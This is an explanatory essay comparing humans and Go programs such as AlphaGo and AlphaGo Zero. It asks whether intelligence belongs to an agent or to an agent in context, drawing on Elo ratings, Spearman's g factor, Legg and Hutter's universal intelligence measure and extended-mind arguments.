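# Is intelligence fixed in the agent or dependent on context? Humans and Go-playing programs compared

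## The question, the game of Go and how playing strength is rated

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in Seoul. Lee, a South Korean professional, was then among the best players in the world. What was the program better at than Lee? Was it more intelligent than he was in any sense, or just better at a board game?

Writers on intelligence would answer differently because they disagree about what it is a property of. Some treat it as a capacity that an agent (a person, animal or program that observes and acts to reach goals) keeps from one setting to another. Others assign it to the agent together with its context, meaning everything outside the agent that affects how well it performs, including tools, surroundings, other agents and culture. Still others hold that it can be judged only against a stated range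 of tasks. Go is useful for comparing these views because the task is narrow, the rules are exact and almost every game has a winner. Researchers can therefore measure skill, the level of performance on a particular task, more cleanly in Go than in most human activities.

Lee has given more than one answer. He said of a move in the second game, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative" (quoted in Dean, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, 2026). At the closing press conference he said he did not feel that AlphaGo was "necessarily better than me", according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. In a lecture ten years later, which the Korean daily 서울신문 covered in *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), he described AI as overwhelming within limited domains and left it to people to set the direction. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer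 who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". These judgements concern different things and need not conflict, since a simple mechanism can produce a creative move.

### The game and the match

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board of 19 by 19 lines. Black plays first, and stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a string of connected stones are called its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's string captures and removes the whole string. A group with two separate empty spaces inside it is safe, because the opponent can never fill both. The ko rule stops the players from endlessly capturing and recapturing the same stone. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under the count in the British Go Association's *How to Play*, the player with the larger total of surrounded territory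 and captured stones wins. White receives about seven points, the komi, for moving second. A weaker player may start with a handicap of up to nine stones.

These few rules allow an enormous number of possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the original AlphaGo paper, gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess. At those rates, the number of possible move sequences has some 360 digits for Go and 124 for chess. No computer can work through all the sequences in either game. The programs that had mastered chess relied on a formula for judging positions partway through a game, but specialists doubted that anyone could find a usable one for Go.

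In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), set out the terms of the Seoul match: Chinese rules, a komi of 7.5, no handicap, and two hours per side followed by three 60-second countdown periods. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth became famous. Move 37 surprised the commentators, and DeepMind's engineers found that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo had also given move 78 an extremely low probability, and it answered with a mistake and lost the game.

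AlphaGo's four-to-one win over Lee is weaker evidence of its superiority than is often assumed. If two players are equal and the games are independent, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four out of five. The games were also not quite independent, since one Korean commentator thought that Lee was reading AlphaGo better by the fourth. Lee's doubt at the press conference was therefore not unreasonable on the score alone. A later version, AlphaGo Master, settled the doubt in January 2017 by winning all 60 of its online games against top professionals, a run that equal players would produce less than once in a billion billion attempts.

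The best human players still play programs in public. On 17 July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, played Black against KataGo, a later open-source program, and resigned after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. Humans sometimes win. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a human victory over a whole series. How much such a win counts depends on the terms of play, especially whether the human started with handicap stones.

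### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo combines two neural networks with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The policy network proposes moves, and the value network estimates who will win. A neural network is a large function with adjustable settings. Training gradually changes these settings until the network's outputs fit the examples.

Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from games between people on the KGS Go Server. It predicted the expert's move in 57.0% of positions held back from training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. They then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training made the winner's moves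 more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any lookahead, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network takes a position and returns a single number, the expected result. Training it on complete human games failed because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share one outcome, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team instead generated 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself. After training on these, the value network's error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

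During a game the tree search ties the networks together by repeating one cycle many times:

1. Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree of positions it has already examined. At each one it takes the move with the highest value of Q + u, where Q is the average result so far of lines through that move and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, and N is the number of earlier visits.
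2. On reaching a position at the edge of the tree, the search evaluates it in two ways and averages the answers. One is the value network's estimate. The other is a rollout, a very fast game to the end between two copies of a much cruder policy.
3. The result goes back up the path and updates Q and N for every move on it.

When the search stops, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The bonus explains how it can choose a move like number 37. Early in the search, P has a large influence, so AlphaGo looks first where a strong human would look. As visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the search depends mainly on Q, so AlphaGo can still choose a move that hardly any human would play if the positions after it keep getting good evaluations.

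This first version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil in October 2015. The version Lee faced had much the same design, but it used larger networks and a value network that had learned from stronger games.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. It describes AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that was trained without human games. AlphaGo Zero has one network instead of two, with separate outputs for the move probabilities and the predicted winner. Its only input is the stones on the board and their recent history, whereas earlier versions also received hand-designed features. It doesn't use rollouts.

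The larger change is that the search now does the teaching. Training starts from random settings, so the first games are close to nonsense. In each position the current network guides a search of 1,600 simulations, about 0.4 seconds of work, and the program picks its move from the result. Because the search looks ahead, its move probabilities are usually better than the network's first guess. Training then pulls the network's guess towards the search's answer, and its predicted winner towards the actual winner. If p and v are the network's move probabilities and predicted result, π the probabilities from the search and z the real result (+1 or −1), training reduces the quantity

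(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's settings from growing too large. A better network makes for a better search, which gives the network better targets, and the cycle repeats. A new version took over the job of generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best.

In the first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. A second run, with a network about twice as deep, took about 40 days and 29 million games.

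Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is fair as a statement about game records, but people still supplied the rules, the scoring, a network shaped to fit a square grid and the fact that a rotated or mirrored board is the same position. Silver and colleagues list these as the items anyone would have to replace for a different game. In this sense AlphaGo Zero is a narrow system, built for a single task. It also learned Go in a different order from humans. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

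### What an Elo rating measures

Statements about how much stronger one player is than another usually rest on the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score between their owners. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Take a lead of 200 points. The exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and equal ratings give 50%. The original AlphaGo paper equates 230 points, a 79% chance of winning, with roughly one amateur rank on KGS, and a difference of one rank is worth about one handicap stone. Run backwards, the formula turns Lee's 4–1 defeat into a gap of about 240 points, with a very wide margin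 of error after only five games.

After each game, the winner takes rating points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. With a common setting that puts 32 points at stake, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 8 points by winning and loses about 24 by losing. The calculation uses only differences between ratings, so a rating has meaning only relative to the pool of players who produced it. This caused a problem when DeepMind rated the versions of AlphaGo, which had mostly played related programs. Ratings based on those games alone were unrealistically high, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee to tie the scale to human play.

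The formula assumes that one number captures a player's strength. If A is likely to beat B and B is likely to beat C, then A must be likely to beat C, by a margin that follows from the other two. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever results do not fit a single number per player, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. In an invented example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 76% of the time. If the organisers schedule only A against B and B against C, A ends up 200 points above B and 400 above C, and the formula gives A a 91% chance against C, when the true chance is 24%. If they schedule only B against C and C against A, B comes first and A last, even though nobody's play has changed.

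Ratings can also mislead without a circle of this kind. Suppose A does beat C, but only 80% of the time instead of the predicted 91%. The order is then right but the predicted score is wrong. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) demonstrates this failure for some games with a perfectly consistent ranking. In Go, the assumption works well enough among ordinary players, but adversarial opponents, which researchers train to exploit one particular program, have beaten programs far stronger than themselves.

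Elo also has a limit that matters more for questions about intelligence. As *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out, it does not inherently model information about the task. A rating from 19 by 19 games with two hours on the clock summarizes those games. The same players might rank differently on a smaller board or with ten seconds a move, and finding out would require playing games under those conditions.

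### Three claims about context

People who say that intelligence depends on context may have any of three claims in mind, and they often run them together:

- **Performance varies with context.** The same agent does better under some conditions than under others.
- **Ranking varies with context.** Which of two agents does better changes with the conditions.
- **Intelligence belongs to something larger than the agent.** What is intelligent is the agent plus parts of its context.

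Hardly anyone disputes the claim about performance. A tired player loses games that a rested one would win, and a program with less time searches less. The claim about ranking says more, and evidence for varying performance is not yet evidence for it. Suppose that two agents each try 100 Go problems, first with plenty of time and then with very little, and solve these numbers of them:

| Invented scores | Two minutes per problem | Ten seconds per problem |
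|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 90 | 55 |
| Agent Y | 70 | 45 |

Both agents' scores depend heavily on the time limit, and the gap between them halves, from 20 problems to 10. But X is ahead in both columns, so it is better at Go problems under either limit. If Y had solved 60 problems at ten seconds, which agent was better would depend on the time limit. That would be a rank reversal, a change of conditions that makes the weaker of two agents the stronger. A rank reversal happens only if the performance of at least one agent changes, but both agents' performance can change a great deal without one.

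In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) make a different kind of claim, about what intelligence belongs to. They argue that it properly belongs to the agent-in-context, the system formed by an agent and the relevant parts of its context, and they conclude that comparing intelligence across such systems is ill-posed. Scores alone could not establish this. If two cars change places when a race moves from tarmac to sand, a mechanic can still describe each car separately by how it runs on each surface. Someone could also accept Barack and Jaegle's view even if the order of players never changed, because every player relied on books and teachers. Rank reversals bear on the view indirectly, by affecting whether a single ordering of agents is a good summary. It is a good summary when reversals are rare, however much the scores change, but when they are common it is misleading and every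 comparison has to name its conditions.

Some researchers who evaluate AI systems already allow for rankings that reverse between contexts. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single leaderboard with a set of winners for each context, such as a type of prompt or a group of users. For every pair of agents, the researchers estimate how much more often people prefer one to the other in that context. They treat the resulting table as the payoffs of a two-player game, and the winners are the agents that the best mixed strategy uses. An agent that beats all others in a context is the only winner, while three agents that beat each other in a rock-paper-scissors cycle all count as winners. The data are preferences, not game results, and the paper relies on earlier work for the premise that agents' strengths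 differ across tasks. It therefore makes the claim that rankings depend on context more precise but provides little evidence for it.

During AlphaGo's development, the policy network that had improved by self-play beat the one that had only imitated humans in more than 80% of their games. But when Silver and colleagues placed each inside the tree search, AlphaGo played better with the imitator. They presume this is because people consider a varied handful of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore, while the improved network concentrates on the single best move. The AlphaGo Zero team found another reversal when they trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did (54.3% against 49.0%) but played much worse. That reversal is unsurprising because the task changed from predicting moves to winning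 games. The reversal inside AlphaGo is more informative because the task was always to win at Go, and the only difference was whether the network was used with search.

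## The view that intelligence is a capacity of the agent

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, and their standing is fairly stable over the years. Since the person is what these results have in common, the obvious place to look for an explanation is in the person. There would be little reason to call one person more intelligent than another if people's rankings changed from task to task as freely as those of AlphaGo's policy networks. The network that had improved by self-play was the stronger player on its own, but it worked less well than the other when combined with the search.

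Most definitions of intelligence treat it as a capacity of the agent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and found that practically all of them describe a property of an individual interacting with an environment. Such a property is a disposition to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass in a cupboard is fragile, for example, even though only a blow would show it. Someone who holds this view can accept that a tired player loses games and that nobody shows intelligence without something to do.

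### Spearman and the g factor

The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, gave this idea its statistical form. He tested 123 people: children at a village school in Berkshire, boys at a preparatory school that mostly trained them for Harrow, and a mixed group of adults. He measured how finely they could tell apart musical pitches, shades of grey or weights by finding the difference at which each person got about eight answers in ten right. He then compared the results with several estimates of intelligence, including the pupils' rank in school examinations and that rank corrected for age. After the correction, a boy who came 20th in the examinations and was 22nd in age ranked above a boy who came 15th and was 16th in age, because his examination rank was two places better than his age rank instead of one.

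Spearman found that the measures correlated positively. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 0 when scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other, and 1 when the two rise together in a straight line. Spearman concluded that the different abilities have a common element, now called the g factor, or g.

Spearman admitted that his experiments were rough. In one hurried session at the preparatory school, the masters left after a few minutes, and some boys tried hard while others plainly didn't care. He thought the session mainly showed the effect of goodwill. This is a problem because a boy who tries hard on every test will do better on every test, so the scores will correlate even if the tests have no ability in common. But the pattern of positive correlations is no longer in doubt. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*,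 reject Spearman's explanation but describe the correlations as invariably positive, whatever the mental task and in many different populations.

A small example shows how to derive a factor from a table of correlations. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests. In the matrices test they complete patterns of shapes, and in the digit span test they repeat strings of digits from memory.

| Invented correlations | Arithmetic | Matrices | Digit span |
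|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Matrices | | | 0.30 |

Assume that every score has two parts, one that reflects g and one peculiar to the test, and that the peculiar parts are unrelated to g and to each other. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its own correlation with g. Write v, a and m for the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic and matrices. Multiplying v × a by v × m and dividing by a × m leaves v², so

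v² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

and v is 0.8. Dividing the top row by 0.8 gives loadings of 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for matrices and 0.5 for digit span. The calculation has not yet used two of the correlations, and they serve as a check: 0.7 × 0.5 is 0.35 and 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.30, as in the table. Real tables never fit this neatly. Researchers look for the loadings that fit best, and they usually need some narrower factors for groups of similar tests as well, with g above them.

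So one number per person can summarize a good deal. In the example, g accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores (the square of 0.8) and 25% of the variation in digit span. But people can still rank differently on different tests. If the scores follow a bell curve, the order of two people picked at random reverses between vocabulary and arithmetic about 31% of the time, and between matrices and digit span about 40% of the time. If the scores were uncorrelated, it would reverse 50% of the time.

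The factor also describes differences within a group and has no absolute level. If everyone gained ten points in arithmetic, no correlation in the table would change. For the same reason, it makes no sense to calculate g for a single Go program. That would require a population of programs and a set of tests that all of them could take. Legg and Hutter argue that human tests are a poor choice for this purpose because they assume that the test-taker is not just a collection of special tricks for answering common IQ questions. This assumption is safe for people but not for machines, since a program made of such tricks might get a respectable score and be next to useless at anything else.

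### Correlations without a single capacity

Finding a factor does not show what causes it. Spearman proposed that the cause was a sort of mental energy that people have in different amounts. Later candidates include the speed of information processing, working memory and brain size. Van der Maas and colleagues agree that several of these matter for intelligence, but point out that none is generally accepted as the single cause of g.

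Some explanations of why test scores correlate don't assume a single cause. In the sampling theory of Thorndike and Thomson, every test draws on many small, unrelated mental processes, and scores correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of them. Critics replied that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although they should draw on few processes. They also noted that forward and backward digit span, which look closely related, correlate only modestly, and that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest.

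Van der Maas and colleagues instead propose mutualism, the idea that abilities strengthen one another as they develop. A better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. They compare the mind to a lake. If biologists measured many lakes and found that those with clean water also had more plants and more kinds of fish, they would not need to suppose that each lake has some amount of general lake quality, because the parts of a lake affect one another, which is enough to make the measurements rise and fall together.

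Their model borrows an equation from population biology. Let xᵢ be the level of mental process i, such as memory or reasoning. Its rate of growth is

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Lᵢ) + aᵢ(xᵢ/Lᵢ) · Σ mᵢⱼxⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other processes j. Here aᵢ sets how fast the process grows, Lᵢ is the limit that it would reach alone, and mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps it. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Lᵢ + Σ mᵢⱼxⱼ

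so each process ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. The simulations used 16 processes with an average limit of 3. If every mᵢⱼ is 0.05 and every limit is exactly 3, each process levels off at 12, because 12 = 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12. Now raise the limit of one process from 3 to 4. That process gains about 1.14, and each of the other fifteen gains about 0.19, although their own limits have not moved.

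Van der Maas and colleagues ran three simulations of 1,000 people each. In the first, the limits were unrelated and the processes did not help each other. The resulting correlations were close to zero and no factor appeared. In the second, the processes still did not help each other, but the limits were correlated at 0.5, as they would be if one underlying capacity affected them all. The resulting correlations were about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data. In the third, the limits were again unrelated but every process helped every other, and the result was much the same as in the second. The g factor in the third simulation was a real feature of the data, but nothing in the simulated people corresponded to it. One person might do well because of a high limit for memory, another because of a high limit for language, and a third because no limit was especially low.

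In the simplest case, the single-capacity and mutualism accounts imply exactly the same correlations, so test scores taken at one time cannot distinguish them. Evidence about development is more useful, though some of it fits both accounts. Scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at eighteen. The mutualism model reproduces this, but van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation of a single capacity also produces predictions that improve with age. Later research on how people's scores change over time distinguishes the accounts better. People with larger vocabularies went on to gain more in matrix reasoning, and people better at matrix reasoning gained more vocabulary, which mutualism predicts and a single fixed capacity does not.

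The model has weaknesses of its own. With 16 processes it has 240 separate values of mᵢⱼ, so it can fit almost any data unless theory or experiment restricts those values. To explain why the tests with the highest loadings also tend to be the most heritable, van der Maas and colleagues have to allow the genetic parts of the limits to correlate slightly after all. They suggest that a full account may combine all three explanations, and that the best way to refute theirs would be to find a single variable that correlates perfectly with g.

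Mutualism therefore threatens the idea of a single capacity much more than the idea that intelligence is in the agent, because the limits and the links between processes are all inside the person. Van der Maas and colleagues would also allow context a role, through loops in which able people find their way into better environments and become even more able. Even then, the tests measure something that the person has acquired and keeps.

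### Universal intelligence

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that "more intelligent" should mean the same thing whether we compare two people or two AI systems, since otherwise we are using one word for two concepts. Several writers have based that common meaning on breadth. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization is the power to steer events towards outcomes that rank high in one's preferences. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess.

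Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They leave efficiency out, on the ground that we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They then turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

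- **π** is the agent, understood as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each next action. What goes on inside the agent plays no part.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Goals come in through the rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
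- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it.
- **Υ(π)** is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their examples of an environment is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a right answer. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices this from the results and changes its guess will earn more. The agent gets no rules or instructions in this set-up, so it has to learn from observations and rewards which guesses earn the most.

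There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all be weighted equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. IQ tests count 10 as correct, and an agent that expects simple patterns will on average do well when simple environments have more weight.

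This choice has critics. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

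### Why a Go program scores low

The weighting gives a narrow system, such as a program that only plays Go, a very low score. Suppose, with invented figures, that an environment with a simple repeating pattern takes 10 bits to describe and that Go with an opponent takes 1,000. The weight of the pattern is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the weight of Go is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. An agent that collects half the reward in the pattern environment adds about 0.0005 to its score, while an agent that wins every game of Go adds at most 10⁻³⁰¹.

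Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue without using invented numbers. They compare it with a basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. The learner usually picks the action with the best record and sometimes picks at random. They rank it above Deep Blue because, although it would be hopeless at chess, it can exploit some regularity in a great many environments, including very simple ones where Deep Blue can do nothing useful. The same argument applies directly to AlphaGo. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

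How AlphaGo Zero is judged here depends on whether the agent is the trained program or its training method. The trained program only plays Go. The training method might well learn another game, but only after people had adapted it, and an agent in Legg and Hutter's set-up gets no such help.

Lee Sedol probably has a far higher universal intelligence than the program that beat him, since a person can spot and use simple patterns of many kinds. But nobody has calculated it, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score all that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specializes in handling information from human senses. An exact calculation is impossible because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but warned that building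 a test from the definition is not straightforward.

### The score as a summary over contexts

Universal intelligence looks like the clearest case of a capacity that an agent has regardless of context. In one respect it is, because Υ(π) is a single number that depends on no other agent, unlike an Elo rating or an IQ. But environments are part of the definition. V(π, μ) is a performance in one context, and Υ adds up such performances over all the contexts in E. An agent can have a high score and do badly in many environments, and two agents can change places from one environment to the next while the sum puts one of them ahead. The order then depends on the weights, as it does for these two invented agents in a world of only two environments:

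| Invented values | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A takes 1 bit and B takes 2 | Score if A takes 2 bits and B takes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.55 |
| Agent Y | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.375 |

Y is more intelligent if A is the simpler environment, and X is if B is. Neither agent has changed.

Which environment is simpler also depends on the choice of reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. K is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment on that machine. Choosing a machine is much like choosing a programming language, since something that takes one line in one language may take fifty in another. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length, and K can't change by more than that. But K is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so a difference of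 100 bits could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be without that restriction. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", with no reward for ever. A legitimate choice of weights gives this one environment 99.9% of the total. Every agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, almost regardless of anything else about them.

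A variation on this trick works for any program. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the chosen program would do, but gives no further reward after the first departure. With enough weight on that environment, the chosen program gets nearly the highest possible score. They point out that even the policy of doing nothing can be rated almost the most intelligent. The same must be true of a program that only plays Go. Conversely, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

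Agents cannot be ranked without the weights, even if one agent is placed above another only when it is never worse and sometimes better. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent meets this condition against any other over all computable environments, because there is always an environment that rewards the second agent for acting as it does and punishes the first for acting differently. Legg and Hutter also use the weights to answer the no free lunch theorem, which concerns averages that count every problem equally.

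Defenders can reply that the troublesome machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they "should be considered unnatural", and their proofs don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change how Lee and a Go program compare. This is a good reply, but it needs an account of which machines are natural, and nobody has a satisfactory one. Leike and Hutter discuss Müller's attempt to identify the natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another, which failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. This just moves the choice to the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also observes. It might also admit some rigged machines. A machine rigged to favour a short program can have fairly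 short translators, so the rule could exclude a machine rigged for an elaborate policy and admit one rigged for doing nothing.

A more modest defence is to treat the reference machine as a convention that everyone knows in advance, like the basket of goods in a price index. Which of two countries is more expensive can depend on the basket, but the index is still useful if the basket is public and resembles what people buy. An agent's expected reward in each environment would then be a fact about that agent, much as fragility is a fact about a glass, but its place in a single ranking would also depend on the reference machine.

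## The view that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context

Legg and Hutter attribute universal intelligence to the agent. Barack and Jaegle agree that intelligence is a disposition, but in *Extended Intelligence* they attribute it to the agent-in-context instead of the agent alone. They mean this as a claim about what kind of thing can be intelligent, not about what the word means or how to test for intelligence.

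The general idea appeared earlier in *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment* (Wakeling and Bak, 2001), which held that intelligence exists only in the context of its environment. The paper's simulation illustrates how much an agent's success can depend on its rivals. In each turn, 251 small neural networks chose between two groups, and those in the smaller group won a point. Each network could remember which group had won in the last few turns. When a single network with a memory of three turns played among 250 with a memory of two, it chose correctly about 99.8% of the time. When the memories ranged from one turn to eight, no network was right even half the time, so all of them would have done better choosing at random. Performance here clearly varies with context, but it doesn't follow that a network's rivals are part of what is intelligent. Barack and Jaegle need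 a further argument for that conclusion.

### From a light bulb to three navigators

Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. It comes in degrees, so someone who makes edible but disappointing pancakes still has some. It also has a minimum, so a rock on a tennis court doesn't count as even a bad tennis player. They define intelligence as a disposition rather than a mechanism because two people with different brains, or a person and a neural network, can be equally good at a task.

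To show how a whole can have a disposition that its parts lack, they describe a circuit with a battery, a wire and a socket. If someone screws in a bulb, it lights. The battery is disposed to produce current, the wire to conduct it and the socket to pass it on to a bulb, but it takes all three to light a bulb. The disposition to light bulbs therefore belongs to the whole circuit.

A thing can have a disposition even when the matching conditional sentence is false. The philosopher C. B. Martin found a counterexample to the claim that a wire is live if, and only if, it would conduct electricity when a conductor touched it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes his example, in which a device senses when a conductor is about to touch a live wire and makes the wire dead at that moment. The wire is live, yet it would not conduct if anything touched it. Philosophers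 call such a device a fink.

Barack and Jaegle therefore give up the idea that the conditional defines the disposition. They keep the weaker claim that whenever a system has a disposition, some conditional of this kind is true of it. In their view, Martin's cases don't threaten the weaker claim because we should judge the conditional by how things actually are. An ordinary drinking glass doesn't harden at the moment of impact, so "If someone struck this glass, it would break" is true of it, even though a philosopher can imagine a glass that does harden.

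An autofink would be a system that is its own fink, with a disposition that something in its own make-up always stops from showing. Barack and Jaegle argue that this is impossible. Suppose part of a system prevents it from responding to the stimulus. Because that part belongs to the system, the system as it actually is would not respond, so the conditional is false and the system never had the disposition. When something looks like an autofink, then, either the disposition isn't there or it belongs to a different system. Thinking that the battery alone could light bulbs would be a mistake of this sort.

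Some philosophers would reject this premise because they think a thing can contain its own fink, as a strong weightlifter might if her arms went limp with fear whenever she gripped a heavy bar. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, are closer to Barack and Jaegle. They deny that a person has a straightforward disposition to follow a rule if relatively permanent features of that person interfere.

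Barack and Jaegle then apply the test to three people with Alzheimer's disease:

- **Otto** has to get from his hotel in Manhattan to the Metropolitan Museum and has no aids. He turns at random and avoids the traffic and the East River. Because the streets form a grid, he gets there in the end.
- **Notto** makes the same kind of trip with a notebook that tells him how to get around Manhattan, and he arrives much sooner.
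- **Wotto** has lost his phone on a hike in the woods. He wants to return to his car but can only wander.

Otto and Wotto have the same illness and no aids, so the difference between them must come from where they are. If Wotto had the disposition to navigate, he would be an autofink, because he doesn't navigate when he tries. Either he lacks the disposition or it belongs to a larger system. Barack and Jaegle think the same holds for every agent, since no agent can perform a task without the parts of its context that the task requires. They conclude that an agent alone always fails the test, and that Otto-in-Manhattan is what navigates.

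### The extended mind

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) introduced Otto and his notebook. Otto hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. A woman called Inga hears the same news, remembers the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the entry in his notebook guides what he does just as her memory guides what she does. If an exact double of Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, the double would have a different belief even though the two men's bodies were identical inside.

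This view rests on the principle that something in the world is part of thinking if it does a job we would count as part of thinking when done in the head. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, before they have decided where to put it. Go players can't do this in a match, since they can't move a stone once they have placed it, but a student who tries out a sequence on a spare board is doing much the same thing.

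Clark and Chalmers also note that removing the external part of a system lowers the competence of the whole, just as losing part of the brain would. Barack and Jaegle build on this observation but go further, concluding that no agent is intelligent apart from its context. Clark and Chalmers write about particular beliefs and thought processes, and they accept that the brain and body make up a portable package of abilities that is interesting in its own right.

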